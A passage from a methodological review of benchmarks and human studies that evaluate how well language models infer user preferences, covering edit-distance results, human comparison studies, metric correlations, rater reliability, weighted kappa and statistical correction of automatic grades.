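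Questions about later choices and behaviour are a stricter test of whether a model has inferred the reason behind someone's choices or only memorised them. Models did worse on these questions than on the original preferences. This result is harder to interpret than a wrong answer about hotels, because many people who like odd hotels also like blockbusters. The researchers checked by hand that each preference could reasonably be inferred, but a cautious model might still not infer it.

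### Separating inference from planning

PICK UP avoids some of these difficulties by having a program follow the inferred labels exactly. In *Inferring the Unspoken*, Xu, Yang and colleagues instead run the same model with and without the true preference. In their benchmark of simulated household robots, the model sees three episodes of a user's past behaviour, such as washing fruit before putting it on the table, and then gets a vague instruction in a new room, such as "Prepare an apple".

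In the three main conditions, the model plans directly from the episodes, states the preference in words and then plans, or receives the true preference and only has to plan. The score is the edit distance between the model's sequence of actions and a reference sequence. In the second condition, which they call InTU, Xu and colleagues can also check whether the stated preference is right.

The table shows two kinds of preference. Choice preferences concern where things go or how to handle them, while order preferences concern the sequence of several subtasks. The reference plans average about 16 actions for choice preferences and about 36 for order preferences. GPT-5.5 and Llama 3 8B received written logs of the episodes, while Gemini 3.1 Pro received video.

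| Model and kind of preference | Preference stated correctly | Edit distance: direct | Edit distance: states it first | Edit distance: true preference given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, choice | 92.5% | 6.07 | 2.41 | 0.14 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, choice | 63.3% | 8.72 | 4.28 | 0.16 |
| Llama 3 8B, choice | 73.0% | 14.74 | 9.67 | 8.22 |
| GPT-5.5, order | 78.0% | 21.92 | 12.48 | 9.77 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, order | 52.1% | 24.51 | 12.57 | 10.24 |
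| Llama 3 8B, order | 67.2% | 31.79 | 25.46 | 19.02 |

On choice preferences, Llama stated the preference correctly more often than Gemini, but its plans were more than twice as far from the reference as Gemini's. A test of behaviour alone would wrongly rank Gemini's inferences above Llama's.

The last column helps separate inference errors from planning errors. When given the true preference, Gemini planned almost perfectly, so nearly all of its distance of 4.28 came from wrong inferences. Llama's plans were still 8.22 away, so most of its distance of 9.67 came from planning. The exact split is uncertain because Llama's results varied widely over the three runs.

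Xu and colleagues conclude that the main obstacle is inferring preferences, not generating actions. Their results for choice preferences fit this well, but for order preferences, most of the stronger models' remaining error did not come from inference. GPT-5.5's plans had a distance of 12.48 from the reference when it first stated the preference it had inferred, and 9.77 when it was given the true preference, so perfect inference would have removed only about a fifth of the error. Part of the 9.77 may not be error, since a plan can respect the user's preference and still differ from the reference.

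Having the model state the preference before planning roughly halved the distance in many cases, although the model gained no new information about the user. A model that plans directly and gets it wrong may therefore have had enough information to infer the preference correctly. PrefEval's reminder had a similar effect.

#### How much comes from the demonstrations

A model may state a user's preference correctly without learning much from the user's behaviour. GPT-5.5 stated 82.0 percent of choice preferences correctly without any demonstrations and 92.5 percent with them. Most of those preferences were evidently what common sense would suggest for the scene and instruction. For order preferences, accuracy rose from 18.7 percent without demonstrations to 78.0 percent with them, so there the model clearly learned from the user. This difference would be lost in an average over both kinds,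 and a high score on choice preferences alone would be weak evidence that a model can infer preferences from demonstrations.

The check on stated preferences also allows no partial credit. It uses keywords and similarity in meaning to decide whether a statement matches the true preference. Suppose the user washes all fruit before cutting it and the model says "wash apples before cutting them". The check has to score this statement as either right or wrong, although the robot would handle apples correctly and make a mistake only when the user asked for another fruit, such as a pear.

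Changing the room exposes some errors of this kind. Gemini stated 68.2 percent of order preferences correctly when the demonstrations and the test took place in the same room with the same objects, but 52.1 percent when the room and objects changed and only the preference stayed the same. GPT-5.5, which worked from written logs, fell from 86.9 to 78.0 percent. Xu and colleagues suggest that the video models had partly learned the layout of the room instead of the user's rule. In the original room, following the layout would often lead to the same actions as following the rule, just as both rankings of the summary formats lead to bullet points until the user opens an app that doesn't support them.

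## Studies with people, and graded human judgements

The papers that introduced CIPHER and PROSE each include a small study to check whether people's choices match the automatic scores. In both studies, people judged texts but did not grade the inferred preference descriptions.

### Choosing and editing in PRELUDE

Gao and colleagues recruited seven evaluators through their personal network and showed them pairs of summaries. One summary in each pair came from CIPHER-5-MPNET, and the other came from either the oracle or in-context learning, the competing method with the lowest edit cost. Each comparison had 15 pairs, three for each kind of document, all from the last 50 rounds of a run.

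The evaluators compared pairs of texts while assuming a style preference that wasn't their own. The survey gave them the true preference set and sometimes a reason for it, such as wanting a film review's main opinions quickly. They chose the text they liked better under that assumption, and the text with more votes won the pair.

CIPHER won 11 of 15 pairs (73.3 percent) against in-context learning. If the two systems were equally good, a result at least this lopsided would occur about 12 percent of the time, so this is fairly weak evidence that people prefer CIPHER's summaries.

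The paper gives CIPHER's win rate against the oracle as 23.7 percent. This is most likely a misprint for 26.7 percent, which would be four wins in 15 pairs. Three wins would be 20 percent, so 23.7 can't be a share of the pairs. It can't be a share of the 105 individual votes either, since 25 votes would be 23.8 percent. In any case, the oracle won most of the pairs.

A majority vote gives no partial credit. A summary that misses one component of the preference and a summary that misses all of them both count as losses to the oracle's summary, and a 4–3 vote counts the same as a 7–0 vote.

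Gao and colleagues also asked three people to edit 20 unlabelled texts, some from CIPHER and some from the oracle. Each text came with an assigned preference, and participants were asked to leave the text unchanged if it already fitted that preference. Averaged over the three people, the edits totalled 211 for CIPHER's texts and 98 for the oracle's. Participants left 60 percent of CIPHER's texts and 76.7 percent of the oracle's unchanged.

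If each system supplied ten of the texts, those percentages correspond to 18 and 23 of 30 readings, a difference of only five. People would then have changed about 21 tokens per text for CIPHER and 10 for the oracle, while the simulated user averaged about 165 and 33 on summaries. So people edited much less, and they changed about twice as many tokens for CIPHER as for the oracle, compared with five times as many for the simulated user. The simulated averages cover whole runs, including early rounds when CIPHER had learned little, which may explain some of the contrast.

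### The comparison with PROSE

Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues had 16 participants, three of them machine-learning researchers, choose between texts from two systems. Each comparison had 20 pairs of texts, covering two email users and two summary users over five runs. Participants preferred the researchers' method to in-context learning alone 69.4 percent of the time and to CIPHER 91.8 percent of the time.

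The paper calls the winning method "PLUME+ICL", but PLUME is the benchmark. The name must refer to PROSE combined with in-context learning (ICL), which had the highest PPCM of all the learning systems.

The winning system combines PROSE's descriptions with in-context learning, so the comparison with CIPHER doesn't isolate the effect of the descriptions. In-context learning alone scored far higher than CIPHER on PPCM, so much of the 91.8 percent may be due to the user's own texts in the prompt. The comparison with in-context learning alone is a better test of what the descriptions add, and that result was closer.

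The winning system's descriptions had a slightly lower average Preference Similarity than those of both CIPHER versions, so the study also doesn't show that they were more accurate. If GPT-4o's grades are roughly right, people strongly preferred the winning system's texts even though its descriptions were no better than those of the system it beat.

Sixteen people each judged 20 pairs, giving 320 judgements, but the texts came from only four of PLUME's nine preference sets. Because in-context learning and PROSE did best on different kinds of preferences, choosing another four sets could have raised or lowered the 69.4 percent.

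Win rates also show little about how much better one text is than another. On PPCM, the combined method scored 0.12 points higher than in-context learning and 1.35 points higher than CIPHER-1. The second gap is about 11 times as large, but the win rate, which cannot exceed 100 percent, rose only from 69.4 percent against in-context learning to 91.8 percent against CIPHER-1.

### People and simulated users in the same task

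Gröner and Chiou tested whether an experiment with people would lead to the same conclusions as a simulation. In the simulation, GPT-4o revised summaries of 20 Wikipedia articles for one of four audiences. In the experiment, each person revised ten summaries for either young children or busy managers.

Both experiments compared three systems: a baseline that learned nothing, in-context learning from up to five earlier edits, and "rolling preferences", which keeps a written list of inferred preferences and updates it after each edit.

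Gröner and Chiou recruited 76 people, of whom 64 finished. They excluded 18 who took less than five minutes and 16 who left the first summary unchanged, which left 30, with 8 to 13 in each group. The second exclusion is questionable, since someone may leave a summary unchanged because it is good enough. But when they included those 16, their conclusions about the three systems stayed the same.

With simulated users, both learning methods beat the baseline after a single edit and then stopped improving. With people, in-context learning showed no significant improvement between the first and last summaries. Rolling preferences did show one, but that group had only eight people, and all of them seemed to have simply cut sentences from the drafts. Gröner and Chiou don't trust that result, and conclude that neither method helped people, contrary to the simulation. With groups this small, the study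 could easily have missed a modest benefit.

The revised texts differed too, especially those for children.

| Revised summaries for children | GPT-4o | People |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 157.3 | 87.6 |
| Different words as a share of all words | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| Reading ease (higher is easier) | 76.8 | 63.6 |

Length partly explains the difference in vocabulary, because longer texts repeat more words. The difference in reading ease is more informative. GPT-4o simplified its language more than people did, which fits its generally more extreme style.

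In the human experiment, the system correctly inferred that the user had "shortened the summary significantly", but it didn't record how long the original and final versions were, and later summaries didn't get shorter. A rater who compared this inference with the user's behaviour would probably still have marked it as right.

### Why two metrics agreed almost perfectly

Gröner and Chiou scored each revision with BERTScore and normalized edit distance. The correlation between the two was −0.99 for simulated users and −0.92 for people. Most of this correlation probably comes from the way the experiment produced its texts, so it is weaker support for both metrics than it appears.

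Both metrics compared a draft with the user's edited version of it. If the user changed nothing, BERTScore was 1 and edit distance was 0. Every change to the wording raised the distance and usually lowered BERTScore. In this setting, both mainly measure how much of the draft the user kept.

Unchanged drafts alone can produce a very strong correlation between edit distance and BERTScore. Suppose users accept half the drafts as they are. In the other half, edit distance averages 0.70 with a standard deviation of 0.10, and BERTScore averages 0.65 with a standard deviation of 0.05. Even if the two metrics are uncorrelated among the edited drafts, their correlation across all drafts is −0.96.

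The data from people fit this explanation. When Gröner and Chiou put back the 16 participants who had left the first summary unchanged, most of the added texts were unedited, and the correlation strengthened from −0.92 to −0.95. In the hot-dog example, where GPT-4o wrote each text separately, the BERTScores differed considerably while the edit distances were almost the same. Three pairs prove little, but they showed no sign of near-perfect agreement. A direct test would be to calculate the correlation for edited drafts only, and then for texts the user and the system wrote independently.

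Before revising each draft, the participants also rated how well it suited the audience, from 0 to 100. These ratings correlated with BERTScore at only 0.37 and with edit distance at −0.32. The two metrics correlated far more strongly with each other than with the ratings. Some of the mismatch may reflect how much effort participants put into revising, since they could give a draft a low rating and then change only a few words.

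### People grading inferences about themselves

Outside the writing benchmarks, researchers have asked people to grade the inferences directly. *Creating General User Models from Computer Use* (2025) describes a system that infers statements about a person from what they do on a computer. In one test, 18 people let it read their last 200 emails. Each person then marked 30 statements as accurate or not, ten from the full system and ten from each of two reduced versions. They also compared the versions' statements side by side, with ties allowed.

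| Version | Statements marked accurate | Win rate in comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 76.2% | 61.8% |
| Without retrieval of earlier statements | 73.3% | 46.3% |
| Without retrieval or revision | 74.4% | 42.0% |

The versions received similar yes/no marks, but the full system did clearly better in the comparisons. One reason is that a statement can be accurate and still reveal very little. For example, participants marked as correct the statement that one user "is aware of the risks associated with investing". Inferring that someone likes clear writing is uninformative in the same way.

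The participants also rated the statements' general accuracy at an average of 6.47 on a scale from 1 to 7, although they had marked about a quarter of the full system's statements as wrong, so an overall grade can be much more favourable than the marks for individual items. Because people saw only what the system had inferred, the test measured precision but not recall.

*LLM-Based User Personas for Recommendations at Scale* (2026) reports a similar gap in a much larger survey. Thousands of users of a video platform saw three videos that represented one group in their viewing history, along with a language model's label for the group. More than 80 percent said the label summarised their history "very closely" or "extremely closely", but 71 percent were strongly interested in more videos on the topic. A label can describe what someone watched without describing what they want to watch next.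 In a second survey, 57 percent preferred the model's labels to topics from an existing database, 20 percent rated them equal, and the remaining 23 percent presumably preferred the database.

Participants may also mark an inference down because they dislike it. In *Privacy Leakage Through AI-mediated Analysis of Smartphone Data* (2026), people rated both the accuracy of inferences from their phone data and their comfort with them. The rank correlation between the two ratings was only 0.263. When people were uncomfortable with an accurate inference, they often explained that the information was sensitive or private. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026) asks separately whether an inference is accurate, meaningful, useful, comfortable and surprising, each on a five-point scale, which distinguishes reactions that a single question about how good the inference is would combine.

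### The user or an outside rater

Users know things about themselves that nobody else does, but they can be wrong about their own habits. *Mimetic Alignment with ASPECT* (Shang, Cutrell and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 20 people from one organisation. The ASPECT system looked for evidence of each person's communication style in workplace data such as meeting transcripts and group chats. It then scored statements from a psychological questionnaire, such as "I always have a lot to say", from 1 to 5.

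Participants rated themselves on the same statements, which gave 1,840 pairs of ratings. Then they saw both sets side by side, with differences of two or more points in red and excerpts from their own conversations as evidence. Agreement was moderate. ASPECT mostly got the relative pattern of a person's traits right but overrated the socially desirable ones.

After reading the evidence, some participants changed their ratings of themselves. Suppose a person first answered 2, the system inferred 4, and the person then settled on 3. The system's error is two points measured against the first answer and one point against the revised answer. Shang and colleagues therefore don't treat the participants' answers as the truth about their style. But seeing the system's score may also lead people to move their ratings towards it, so a study should record both answers.

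Participants also ranked three replies to each of ten workplace scenarios and rated them from 1 to 5, without knowing which system had written each one. Overall, they preferred replies based on the inferred profile to replies based on their own ratings and to generic ones, though results varied widely between people and scenarios. The prompts for the replies based on the inferred profile also included excerpts from the person's real conversations, so this preference doesn't show that the inferred ratings were more accurate than the self-ratings.

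An outside rater can compare an inferred description carefully with a stated preference, but can't recognise a correct inference that the user never stated. Suppose a user asks for short emails but always adds two paragraphs of background to the drafts. A system might infer that the user wants the full context. An outside rater would mark this as wrong, but the user might agree with it when shown the edits.

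In PLUME and PRELUDE, the assigned preference is complete by definition, so an outside rater can use it to grade a description. Real users are better placed than outside raters to grade descriptions of their own preferences, with evidence from their behaviour as a check. Sometimes neither the user nor the behavioural evidence can show which description is correct. In *Whose Boat Does it Float?* (2025), many descriptions of a user could explain the same choice, so GPT-4o judged only whether each description explained it, and agreed with people 90 percent of the time.

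### How a graded study would work

To measure partial correctness, raters need to grade the description itself and mark each type of error separately. An anchored scale helps by defining each grade in words, ideally with an example. For a single component, 2 could mean that the description would have the same effect as the true component, 1 that it covers only part of the component or is too general, and 0 that the component is missing. A reversed component, such as "never use emojis" when the true preference is "use emojis", needs a separate mark because it is worse than an omission.

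Here is an invented example for PLUME's news user.

| True component | Closest inferred component | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| Adopt a step-by-step structure | Present events as numbered steps | 2 |
| Include a simile | None | 0 |
| Use ampersands instead of "and" | Use ampersands for conjunctions | 2 |
| Write in the style of a children's book | Use a playful tone | 1 |
| None | Use emojis | False addition |

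The description gets five of eight points for coverage, and one of its four components is a false addition. Another description could get the same coverage score with no false additions, or with three that the user would hate. A single overall grade would hide this difference. Raters could also mark whether each false addition is harmless or would make the text worse.

The study should also include descriptions of known quality, without telling the raters which they are. A paraphrase of the complete true preference can serve as the oracle, since a word-for-word copy would be too easy to recognise. If the paraphrases average 3.6 out of 4, a perfect inference would score about 3.6, not 4. Another user's preference set would show what a worthless description scores.

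The most useful addition would be a comparison of people's grades for complete sets and for the same sets with one component removed. The subset experiment on PLUME used such reduced sets but reported only correlations. If people graded complete descriptions clearly higher than those with three of four components, this would show that the scale can distinguish a fully correct inference from a partly correct one.

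Every description needs several raters who work independently, because one person's grades are often unreliable. If $r$ is the reliability of one rater and the raters' errors are random and independent, the average of $k$ raters has reliability

$$r_k = \frac{k\,r}{1 + (k-1)\,r}.$$

In *Puda*, a single rater's reliability was 0.47. By this formula, three raters would reach about 0.73 and eight about 0.88, which matches the study's own figure for eight. Averaging doesn't remove errors that the raters share, for example if they all misread the scale in the same way.

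### When 0.9 agreement isn't enough

Researchers often report a weighted kappa when two raters use a graded scale, such as scoring descriptions from 0 to 4, and the choice of weights can change the result considerably.

| Description | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First rater | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Second rater | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

They give the same grade to three of the five descriptions, so the observed agreement is 0.6. The first rater uses each grade once, so the agreement expected by chance is 0.2. Ordinary kappa is then

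$$\kappa = \frac{0.6 - 0.2}{1 - 0.2} = 0.5.$$

Quadratic weighting squares the difference between the grades. The observed squared differences are 1, 0, 0, 1 and 0, which average 0.4. To find the amount expected by chance, compare each of the first rater's grades with each of the second rater's. The average squared difference over those 25 pairs is 4, so

$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{0.4}{4} = 0.9.$$

The same ratings therefore show either mediocre or excellent agreement. The weighted figure is reasonable for ranking descriptions roughly from bad to good, but misleading for finding the fully correct ones. The first rater gives the top grade only to description A, and the second rater gives it to none. If we reduce the scale to "fully correct" or "not fully correct", they agree on four of five descriptions, or 0.8, but chance agreement is also 0.8, so kappa is 0.

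Five descriptions are far too few for a real study, but the problem doesn't depend on the sample size. A quadratic kappa depends mostly on distinguishing good descriptions from terrible ones, which is usually easy. A study of partial correctness should also report agreement at the top of the scale, with separate figures for agreement on missing components and on false additions.

### Correcting automatic grades with a few human ones

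It is too expensive to have people grade every description a benchmark produces, but a small number of human grades can correct a much larger number of automatic ones. Deriu, von Däniken and colleagues (2023) developed a method of doing this for comparing two systems in *Correction of Errors in Preference Ratings from Automated Metrics for Text Generation*.

Let $p$ contain the true shares of wins, draws and losses for system A. An automatic metric makes mistakes, so it reports different shares on average,

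$$\hat{p} = \mu\, p,$$

where $\mu$ is a confusion matrix. Each column covers one human verdict and gives the probability that the metric will report a win, a draw or a loss in such cases. Researchers estimate the matrix from pairs that both people and the metric have judged.

An invented example without draws shows how the correction works. A language model compares 1,000 pairs of texts and prefers system A in 70 percent of them. People judge 100 of the same pairs. When people prefer A, the model agrees 90 percent of the time. When they prefer B, the model still picks A 40 percent of the time. If $p$ is now A's true win rate, then

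$$0.70 = 0.90\,p + 0.40\,(1-p),$$

which gives $p = 0.60$. The model had exaggerated A's lead.

The correction depends on accurate estimates of the error rates. If the model really picks A in 50 percent of the cases where people prefer B, the same calculation gives $p = 0.50$, and A has no lead. With only about 40 such cases in the human sample, 40 and 50 percent are hard to tell apart. Deriu and colleagues therefore calculate a range of plausible matrices and win rates, and declare a winner only if one system is ahead in nearly all of them. They collect human ratings in batches and stop once a comparison is clear.

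They tested the method on chatbots, summaries and machine translation. Without correction, the metrics agreed with the human evaluation in only about half the comparisons between systems. Most disagreements were significant differences in the metrics where people's ratings showed none. With the correction, no comparison in the main results came out the opposite way from the human evaluation. Agreement was 87 to 93 percent for chatbots, 90 to 93 percent for the relevance of summaries, and 65 percent for translation. Most remaining disagreements were differences that the human ratings alone hadn't shown. Some may be real, because the corrected evaluation uses more data.

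The method needed about half the usual number of human ratings for chatbots, and a smaller share for summaries and translation. Most of the saving came from stopping early. The same procedure with human ratings alone needed 59 percent of the usual number for chatbots, 43 percent for summaries and 34 percent for translation. Adding the metrics reduced these shares by up to ten percentage points for chatbots, four for summaries and one for translation.

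For grades on a scale, a simpler correction is enough to fix a judge that is too generous or too strict. Let $f$ be the automatic grade and $y$ the human one. With $N$ automatic grades and a random sample of $n$ items that people have graded too, the corrected average is

$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\,(y_j - f_j).$$

If a model gives 1,000 descriptions an average grade of 2.6, and its grades average 0.4 higher than people's on a sample that people also graded, the corrected average is 2.2. Newer methods known as prediction-powered inference build on this correction. They also calculate the uncertainty of the result and can give the model's grades less weight when they are poor.

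The benefit depends on how well the automatic grades correlate with the human ones across items. With the best weighting and a very large number of automatic grades, the number of human ratings needed for a given precision falls by a fraction $\rho^2$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the two. A correlation of 0.9 would save 81 percent of the ratings. Gröner and Chiou found a correlation of 0.37 between BERTScore and people's ratings of drafts, which would save 14 percent.

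A correction for one system may not work for another. Deriu and colleagues found that the confusion matrix differed for each pair of systems. In a preference benchmark, a judge might overrate PROSE's long lists but not CIPHER's short phrases, so people would have to grade a random sample from each. The method also treats human ratings as correct, so it repeats any mistake the raters share.

These methods correct averages, not the grade of any single description. If the human raters only choose the better text, the corrected result is still only a win rate. To correct a judge's figures on missing components and false additions, people have to mark both on the same descriptions. Each figure needs its own correction, because a judge may detect nearly every omission and still miss most of the false additions.
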